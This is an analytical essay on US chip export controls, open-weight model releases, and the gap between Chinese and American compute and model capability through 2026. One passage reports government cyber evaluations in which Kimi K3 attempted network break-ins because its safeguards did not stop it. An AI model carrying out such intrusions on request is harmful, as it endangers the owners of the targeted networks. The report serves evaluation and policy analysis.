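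The formula also ignores better algorithms. Suppose efficiency gains make each operation four times as valuable every year, and Chinese developers get every gain as soon as Americans do. Fourfold was Amodei's guess in 2025 for software and hardware together. The growth factor then rises from 4 to 16, and both lags fall by half, to about 8 and 11 months. A released model three months behind the American frontier would save Chinese developers only 5 or 8 months. The shorter lags look more realistic, since Anthropic's *2028* puts the actual American lead at "at least several months". A larger compute gap still makes a download more valuable.

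A release also reduces the time that defenders have. In the first example, without a release, a Chinese company trains an equal model 15.5 months after an American company trains one with a new ability. Pilz and colleagues regard this interval as time for the leaders to warn others and use their better models to repair weaknesses. If a developer publishes an equivalent model after three months, defenders have only three months, however large the compute gap is. American developers may still be far ahead by then, but their lead does not protect a hospital with unpatched software.

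### What if the releases keep coming?

A downloaded model soon falls behind the frontier, but a laboratory can keep replacing it with newer releases. Suppose that some developer releases a model every six months, each three months behind the frontier when it appears. The best free model is then always between three and nine months behind. As long as China's own training lags by more than nine months, chip controls could double the compute gap without making the models available to Chinese laboratories any worse.

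Someone who wants to deny capabilities would call this a complete failure, but someone who wants to limit training capacity would not, because China still depends on a supplier. If releases stopped the day after one appeared, a gap of 6 months would leave China waiting 12.5 months before its own training produced anything better, and a gap of 12 months would leave it waiting 18.5. The frontier would keep moving during that wait. A developer might stop releasing weights for commercial reasons, as Meta did for a time, or because its government ordered it to. Military planners who expect a long rivalry would be unwise to rely on such a supply, though the risk might not matter to those who expect an imminent war.

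This dependence mattered more in 2023, when Chinese military researchers were adapting Meta's Llama, than it does in 2026, when Chinese companies publish most of the strongest free models. A laboratory in Shanghai that downloads Moonshot's latest model depends on a company that answers to the Chinese government. Moonshot can keep supplying new models only as long as it can train them, so steady Chinese releases are a reason to look at how many chips Chinese companies have. The releases also show that the controls have not so far kept China from training strong models.

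Released weights can also help developers train new models. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer make better use of a small number of chips. However, it also works with closed models, and it leaves the developer reliant on someone else's progress. A released model that can write training code and plan experiments adds to a laboratory's skill, but the laboratory still needs chips to run the experiments. Researchers also learn better algorithms from released models and papers. These algorithms get more out of every chip, which helps the side with more chips at least as much.

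These routes blur the distinction between what a country's models can do and its capacity to train new ones. Releasing weights mainly improves what the models can do, but it also adds something to training capacity. It can make a skilled laboratory with 50,000 chips more productive, but it cannot give that laboratory the million chips a competitor may have.

### Could a lead become permanent?

If models only help people with their work, a lead in training capacity is an advantage that each side must keep renewing. That lead might become more than this if models start to do most of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on its own progress toward this. The Council on Foreign Relations ranked the report as arguably more important than the government's order against the company's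 models later that month.

A lead in computing power could start to widen on its own. Suppose American laboratories have six times the computing power of Chinese ones, and their models become so good at research that American training improves twice as fast as Chinese training. The effective gap then doubles every year, from 6 to 12 to 24, even if neither side's number of chips changes. Anthropic's paper describes a milder version, in which more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the process speeds up as models take over more of the research. The paper estimates that if the US and its allies restrict both chips and distillation, they may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei had suggested in 2025 that a temporary lead might become durable in this way.

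Rhodium Group treats this as the main disagreement behind current policy. Anthropic and many officials and analysts who favor strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and others who favor sales think self-improvement will be another step in AI's ordinary development. In their view, stricter controls would push China to make its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium writes that models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but may be getting close.

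There are good reasons to doubt that the leader would pull far ahead. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently, and no company has left the others behind. A model may produce a better algorithm in an hour, but testing it on a large run can take weeks, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers take about two years to build. Ideas also spread. Pilz and colleagues note that even secret methods get out through leaks and employees who change jobs, and that other researchers often discover them independently. A country with slightly weaker models could also make better use of them. Anthropic warns that China might make up for less capable models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services, and it says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

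Still, none of these limits rules out a lead of a year or two, and even a year could matter a great deal if models were improving very quickly. If the gap in the example doubled each year for only three years, it would grow from 6 to 48. Even if Chinese laboratories then learned all the new methods at once, the United States would have had three years to use its better models for weapons, defenses and chip design.

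Some who worry about self-improvement also want the United States to have a lead so that its laboratories can go slower. Rhodium explains that even if the process is dangerous enough to call for speed limits on American laboratories, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. In the simple model, a lag of 15.5 months would let American companies spend six months on extra safety testing and still be ahead. But if a company releases a model three months behind the frontier, every laboratory in the world, including the less careful ones, can start from that model.

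People who strongly believe that controls should limit training capacity should be more cautious about some released weights. If a model can do the work of a good AI researcher, it is both a product and part of the equipment for making other models, and the Bucy report recommended the tightest controls on production equipment. The recipient would still need chips to run many copies and test their ideas, so the chip shortage would still limit what it could do. But the usual reassurance that released weights provide only existing capabilities would be much less convincing.

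### Free weights and controlled chips

Letting developers publish weights while keeping chips from China best fits the training-capacity reading. The Trump administration recommended roughly this combination in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in full in AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommends that the government "create a supportive environment for open models" but leave the decision to publish to developers. It also describes computing power as essential to both economic growth and new military capabilities, and recommends denying it to foreign adversaries. To enforce this, it suggests using features that reveal a chip's location and adding new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

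The plan supports open models because startups can adapt them, businesses can run them on sensitive data, and researchers need them. It adds that models founded on American values could become global standards. It does not say that releasing weights is harmless because China lacks the chips to build on them. Its section on chips mentions military capabilities but not successive generations of frontier models. Supporting open models while restricting chips is therefore consistent with an aim of limiting training capacity, but the administration may just have wanted American technology to spread among friendly countries and had a separate reason for withholding hardware from rivals.

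One passage does suggest that officials expected abilities to spread. It says the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future", and recommends testing the American models to prepare. A government that thought it could permanently keep those abilities from China would not plan this way.

In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan by researchers at the Washington think tank, Caleb Withers notes that the Commerce Department's 2024 report on open models left room for later restrictions. He thinks the plan arguably does too, despite its support for open weights. He still agrees with making open weights a priority, because Chinese open models were by then ahead of American ones in both ability and use.

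The administration did not consistently follow the plan's provisions on chips. It opened the way to H200 sales six months later, then tightened the rules on rented computing in November 2026.

A year after the plan, the debate was about weights released by Chinese laboratories. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), in July 2026 the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Some people accused Anthropic, which had not signed, of wanting a ban to protect its business.

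Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never asked for one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greater fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for lasting military superiority or extreme repression. He wrote that whether these models had open weights was "irrelevant" to this fear, and that the most dangerous one might be a model that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. He proposed ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and acting against smuggling and large-scale distillation. He wrote that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

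His lesser fear was that someone would use a powerful model, from any country, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the model itself would behave dangerously. He accepted that open weights might be riskier here, since nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because those businesses are not the likely attackers. He proposed requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

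In Amodei's scheme, chip controls limit training capacity, while tests are meant to catch particular dangerous capabilities. This is more coherent than using one policy for both. The scheme also restricts the release of weights, since a model that failed the tests would presumably stay closed, or at least wait for better safeguards. Its weak point is enforcement outside the United States. Amodei acknowledged that the tests would work only if they were global and included China, and he thought cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because China would be in danger too.

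His statement concentrates on Chinese models and barely addresses the possibility that an American company publishes a model close to the frontier. By his own reasoning, such a release would not let China overtake the United States, because China would only be downloading what the United States already has. It could still give the Chinese army a model on par with the best American ones for some months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly American developers produce something better and whether the army has an urgent use for the model.

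The companies on the other side of the July dispute agreed with Amodei about a ban, but their agreement on weights does not settle the question of chips. Nvidia makes money when people run open models on its hardware, and its chief executive at the time also wanted to sell that hardware to China. Amodei's case for tolerating Chinese open models depends partly on keeping the chips out of China.

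## Does the capacity to run models count as a third target?

The capacity to run models is now an official target, but it became one late. At first the controls limited this capacity because developers train and run models on the same chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from CSIS, describes the 2022 and 2023 rules as covering chips for both purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the running of models when it restricted memory chips in December 2024, and it used the phrase "training or running" in its November 2026 rule on rented computing. This complicates the argument about released weights, because a company that downloads a model can use it only as widely as its chips allow.

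Moonshot ran into this limit with a model it had trained itself. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A week later it published the model's weights, so any company with spare chips could offer K3 to its own customers.

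### How many chips does one copy need?

When Moonshot released K3, the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall ability, behind two closed American models, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Moonshot has since published a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model presumably needs even more hardware.

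K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits each. At 8 bits to the byte, they take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

The published files are a little larger, at 1,560 gigabytes according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026), partly because the 4-bit format also has to store scaling factors. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could barely hold the weights. Three standard servers of eight chips each have 1,920 gigabytes, which leaves 360 for the text the model is working on. A data center can rent Chinese companies 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, before the remote access rule applies. Those chips could hold

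760 ÷ 24 ≈ 31 copies of K3.

The 760 chips could have held 95 copies of an earlier Moonshot model, K2.6, or three times as many. K2.6 has a trillion weights and takes up about 555 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, so each copy fits on one eight-chip server. As the best models get bigger, the same chips run fewer copies of them. Newer chips make up for this if a company can buy them. A developer's post on Hugging Face lists a single server of eight Nvidia B300s as enough for K3, but BIS still presumes it will refuse licenses to export chips that fast to China.

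Memory determines how many copies fit, but the number of people each copy can serve depends on speed. Moonshot divided most of K3 into 896 parts called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, less than 4% of the total. The chips must therefore hold all the weights but do arithmetic with only a small fraction of them for each token. Different conversations need different experts, so a large group of chips that handles many conversations together wastes less time than a small one. Northflank, another cloud company, writes that Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for commercial service.

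### A cyber unit and a national economy

Suppose 24 H100s can run one copy of K3, which is enough for 100 AI agents working at once. If a military cyber unit has 200 staff and each supervises ten agents, the unit needs 20 copies, or 480 chips. That is 60 servers, which would fit in one room of an ordinary data center. The unit could benefit even with fewer chips, because a single copy might find a flaw that gets the unit into an important network.

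Now suppose that 50 million Chinese office workers each keep one agent running. Assuming each copy of the model can run 100 agents, they need 500,000 copies, or 12 million H100s. Here the thousandth copy is worth about as much as the first, since each one helps another 100 people. The economy would need 25,000 times as many chips as the cyber unit, however many agents a copy can actually run.

Releasing K3's weights therefore gave the cyber unit nearly everything it needed and the economy much less. Some uses that worry US officials are closer to the economy's case. A police force needs many copies of a model to read every message in a large city, and so does an army to sift all its intercepted communications. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described large models as well suited to the battlefield because they can quickly review and summarize large volumes of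 information. An army with the weights but few chips could do this for only some of its information.

### Why demand for running models grew

Early chatbots answered immediately. Reasoning models, which became common after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, first write many intermediate steps. If a model writes 9,700 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, it generates about 33 times as many tokens as one that answers directly, and each token requires computation on the chips.

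Agents use even more tokens, since they work through a task in many steps, reading the results of each before choosing the next. Moonshot's K2 Thinking could make 200 to 300 calls to tools such as a web browser in one sequence, according to the consultancy Digital Applied. At 500 tokens a step, a task with 250 steps takes 125,000 tokens. AllThings.How's *Kimi K2.6* explains that Moonshot then aimed K2.6 at "agent swarms", in which many agents share a job.

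Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, also consists largely of running the model. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, has the model attempt each one many times, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. With 100,000 problems, 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes 64 billion tokens. If each of the 100 agents on a copy of K3 writes 50 tokens a second, one copy produces 5,000 tokens a second and would take 148 days to finish, while 31 copies would take about five days.

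The attempts don't depend on each other, so the copies of the model that generate them can be in different buildings as long as they receive the updated weights regularly. A company can also use its chips to serve customers during the day and generate attempts at night. So the capacity to run models has become part of the capacity to train them. But a developer still needs a large, tightly connected cluster for the earlier stage of training, when the model learns from huge amounts of text.

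### The December 2024 memory controls

A chip that is generating text often spends more time waiting for memory than doing arithmetic. To write one token in a single conversation, it reads each weight it needs and uses it for about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At 4 bits per weight, that is four operations per byte. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle almost 99% of the time. Serving many conversations together helps, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for all of them, but it must also keep rereading a separate record of each conversation. In most training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters more.

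When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it called the memory "critical to both AI training and inference at scale". It set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded. The bureau measured speed relative to area for the same reason it used a density test for processors.

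The memory controls were aimed mainly at Chinese chipmakers. BIS noted that China's own AI chips relied on imported memory, and it wanted to slow China's efforts to make them. A shortage of memory would limit both what Chinese companies could train on those chips and how many people they could serve. But when BIS explained why it excluded this memory from its lighter licensing procedures, it mentioned only the danger that someone would divert it to train advanced models. Limiting inference was one of BIS's reasons for the controls, but apparently not the main one.

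The new limit did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. BIS thought its existing processor rules were enough to control those products, but those rules restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance. Companies could still export a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory to China without a license, and Nvidia was selling one.

### The H20

Nvidia introduced the H20 for Chinese customers in 2023. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as a slower version of the H100. It does arithmetic more slowly than the H100, but its memory is no slower.

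| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,400 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |

Training a model on H20s would take almost seven times as many chips as training it on H100s. For generating text, the H20 could be about as good as the H100 and sometimes better. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* calls it an inference chip. If BIS had mainly wanted to limit the capacity to run models, it probably would not have left the H20 unrestricted for its first year and a half.

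In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The government said the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the government's reason was that the chip might end up in "a supercomputer in China". It is hard to tell from this reason whether the target was training models or running them, because BIS defines a supercomputer by its total speed and physical size, so a big enough AI cluster can count as one whatever its owner does with it.

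Three months later the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licenses. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" nowhere near the state of the art, as The Star's *Nvidia says it will resume sales of 'H20' AI chips to China* (2025) reports. He also cited the progress of Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. His description is fair if the concern is training, but he leaves out the memory that made the H20 good at running models. His argument about Huawei concerns who sells chips to Chinese companies, and it would apply to almost any chip Huawei might soon match.

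Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different explanation, saying the United States had used the H20 restriction as a bargaining tool in trade talks with China that May, according to Export Compliance Daily. If so, the episode is weak evidence of what officials thought Chinese companies would do with the chip. The Commerce Department began issuing licenses on August 8, according to Digital Pakistan.

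In its next rule for China, in January 2026, BIS set a limit on memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's memory speed is 4,800, so the limit excludes later chips but allows one that runs models better than either the H20 or the H100.

### Renting chips to run models

In January 2025, BIS still treated rented chips differently depending on how customers used them. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies with special approval to build data centers abroad needed permission to train the most advanced closed models for customers from outside a group of close allies. That condition did not prohibit them from renting out computing for inference, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

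Under the November 2026 rule, a data center operator counts all the computing power it provides to Chinese companies, whether they use it to train models or to run them, except for commercial recommender systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing that Chinese companies need "to develop and deploy" frontier models. That summary is not official, but it fits this rule well.

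There is also a practical reason to cover both training and inference, since an operator may not be able to tell them apart. A customer generating billions of tokens a day could be answering the public or producing attempts for reinforcement learning. If BIS had restricted only training, a Chinese laboratory could have done much of its reinforcement learning abroad and called it inference.

TPP is a poor measure of running capacity, though. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 fits on two servers instead of three. An operator limited to 12 million TPP could therefore run 47 copies on H200s, compared with 31 on H100s. The rule may even encourage Chinese companies to run their models abroad, since they can still split inference among operators that each stay below the threshold. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may now train at home and run inference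 overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Is running capacity too common to deny?

Running a model takes so little hardware that the United States probably cannot stop a determined government from doing it. In a post on Hugging Face, one hobbyist describes plans to run K3 on 16 linked Nvidia desktop machines, which together have about 2,000 gigabytes of memory. The hobbyist's group had already linked that many machines but did not yet have K3 working on them. A Chinese ministry could do much better with domestic chips, older Nvidia chips bought legally, or smuggled ones.

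The number of smuggled chips alone may be large. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server power and cooling, that would be equivalent to a million H100s. They could run more than 40,000 copies of K3, enough for any plausible number of cyber units.

The reply is that scale matters more than access. In the example above, the million chips would support about 4.2 million agents, fewer than one for every ten of the 50 million office workers, leaving nothing for training. Moonshot's closed subscriptions also suggest that chips were scarce, although OpenAI, which faced no export controls, paused new ChatGPT subscriptions in 2023 because of a chip shortage too. Better software can also relieve a shortage. A small helper model that drafts text for K3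 to check raised the speed for each user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, according to the Hugging Face post that lists hardware for K3. This method makes Chinese chips more productive, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap with American companies, which can use it too.

I find the reply convincing about economic competition and much less so about weapons.

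## What does the record since 2022 show?

Chinese developers have kept training strong models with a small fraction of America's computing power, and those models are usually less than a year behind the best American ones. The controls have therefore done poorly at keeping particular capabilities out of China. Their record at limiting China's capacity to train new models is mixed, because the gap in computing power is large but the lag in models has not grown.

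Capability denial succeeds if China lacks the feared capabilities or gets them long after the United States does. A limit on training capacity succeeds if the compute gap widens and China releases fewer frontier models or releases them later. The gap can be measured as an absolute difference or as a ratio. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the aim as a wider absolute gap, which is easy to achieve in a growing industry. If the United States goes from 10 million chips to 40 million while China goes from 2 million to 8 million, the absolute gap quadruples, but the ratio stays at five to one. The ratio matters more for how many months China trails.

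### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that every frontier model by this measure since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this gap also roughly measures China's lag.

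The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group in the US Commerce Department, found a longer lag. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

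CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted each model's ability into a score. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by roughly ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was level with American models that were only two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests seems to explain the difference. CAISI had committed to its list in advance and included private tests, which developers cannot easily train for. CAISI is part of the department that enforces the chip controls, but it is not obvious which result would suit that department better.

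The next strong Chinese model trailed US models by less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By release date, the lag was six months overall and four months in cyber. Release dates are an imperfect measure because developers hold finished models back for different lengths of time.

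Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. But Stanford's AI Index had already reported 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), so these figures don't form a single series.

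The percentage gap between two models also depends heavily on how hard the tests are. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. An average dominated by tests on which every good model scores close to 100% will show near parity, even if one model is far better at difficult work.

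None of the measurements in months shows Chinese models falling further behind, and there are hints in the 2026 figures that the lag may be shrinking. If the controls target the capacity to train new models, this is evidence against their effectiveness, because they should delay Chinese models. There is also little sign that they have reduced the number of Chinese models. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst took Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence that the success of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was not a one-off.

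### How large is the compute gap?

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to calculate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

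Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million, based on what its AI industry needs. A separate estimate based on supply was nearly identical, though *How Much Compute Does China Have?* acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

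China's own chips have not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes the shortfall to the controls on chipmaking machines, which have left the Chinese manufacturer SMIC stuck with an older production process. The council calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027, its output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

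CFR's forecast may be too pessimistic about Huawei. For Huawei's share to fall that far while it makes five times as many chips, Nvidia's output would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, but total sales of AI computing power have lately grown only about 2.5-fold a year. At that slower rate Huawei's share would fall only to about 4%, so Huawei is not catching up in either case. These figures are the best evidence that the controls limit China's capacity to train new models, though Huawei might have struggled to match Nvidia even without them.

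### What do Rhodium's scenarios assume?

In December 2026, Rhodium Group projected the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms under two policy scenarios. In the strict scenario, the U.S. government acts against smuggling and remote access and cancels H200 licenses. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud companies.

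| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12x, up from 6x | 17x | 5x |
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |

The ratios give a rough idea of how much production the optimistic cases assume. A gap of 17x means that Chinese firms have about 6% as much computing power as the United States, 5x means 20%, and 3x means 33%. If the American total is the same in every case, strong production adds about 14 percentage points under the strict policy and 13 under the transactional one. To add that much, China's factories would have to make chips with about a seventh of the computing power installed in the United States, on top of what they make in the weak case. Huawei makes 4% of Nvidia's output, which is far below that level, although China has other chip designers and Nvidia sells to the whole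 world.

Strict enforcement matters most if Chinese production stays weak, because the 2030 gap is then more than three times as large as under the transactional policy. If production is strong, the gap under strict enforcement is 5x in 2030, slightly smaller than the initial 6x. So by the end of the decade, the controls on chipmaking machines could matter more than the controls on chips. The scenarios treat production as independent of policy, but some critics think strict controls would speed up Chinese production.

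Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slower connections between chips than the H100. Nvidia could sell H800s to China until the October 2023 rule took effect. The final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 2,000 chips running for 58 days, not counting earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of V3, R1, and models from several other developers.

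| Model | Released | Training compute, in operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| V3, updated version (DeepSeek) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

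R1 did as well as Grok 3 with about one ninetieth of the training compute. R1 was built for reasoning, which helps on many of these tests, but the comparison still shows that a large cluster does not guarantee a better model. R1 was also close to the frontier, since OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141, within the margin of error of R1's score.

The Biden administration had published the Diffusion Rule only a week earlier, and *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes US policy swinging "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". Critics of the controls argued that chip scarcity had made Chinese engineers more efficient, while Amodei saw little more than the usual efficiency gains.

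The next year gave Amodei's view some support. DeepSeek did not overtake the American developers. Its V4 Pro came out 16 months after V3 and was eight months behind them by CAISI's measure. The table shows that Chinese training runs barely grew in 2025. K2 Thinking used only about a quarter more compute than V3, while GPT-5 probably used about 16 times as much as K2 Thinking. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but that estimate is speculative too. If chips were scarce, one would expect training runs to grow this little.

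However, K2 Thinking also scored eight points higher than V3 with almost the same compute. Its developers evidently had better methods, some perhaps learned from others. DeepSeek also improved on price. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* said DeepSeek's earlier models cost more and performed worse than American ones, but by May 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

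### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot trained the model on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Several sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied this, but it did not deny the arrangement or say what the chips were. Their location is also unclear, so they could be licensed imports, smuggled chips or rented chips in another country.

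No figure for K3's training compute is public, but two rough calculations give an idea of it. If 20,000 H200s ran for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform

20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

The other calculation starts from the model. Training takes about six operations for each weight the model uses on each token. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so if Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total would be

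6 × 104 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations.

The 90 days and the 30 trillion tokens are both assumptions, but K3 probably took several times as much compute as any Chinese model in the table, and perhaps nearly as much as GPT-5 did a year earlier. Moonshot also improved its methods. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company said it got about 2.5 times as much improvement from a given amount of compute as with K3's predecessor.

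The result was very good at coding. genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, writes that K3 was the first open model to beat every closed one on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites without knowing which model built them. On Moonshot's own choice of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

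K3 did much worse in cyberattack tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target's machine, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

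But K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, and the best American models completed it only six or seven times. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would be harder to break into. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. At most, the controls delayed China in gaining this capability.

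There is little public evidence about the other capabilities that worried officials in 2022. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were right. These evaluations do not cover hypersonic missiles, nuclear weapons or surveillance.

American officials and journalists drew different lessons from K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip that US rules bar from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. The Next Web concluded that the controls had not worked as intended. These views are compatible, since a rule that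 would be useful if companies obeyed it can fail because they break it.

Moonshot's conduct suggests that chips remain its main constraint. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in late July, soon after the pause in subscriptions, that the company wanted more Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, for a much larger successor. In November, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia after BIS announced the remote access rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is unusually direct evidence of a control taking computing power away from a Chinese frontier developer, although Moonshot may find the chips elsewhere.

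### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

K3 and V3 are weak tests of the controls because Chinese companies could get around them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Without those chips, a sevenfold gap would have been more than tenfold.

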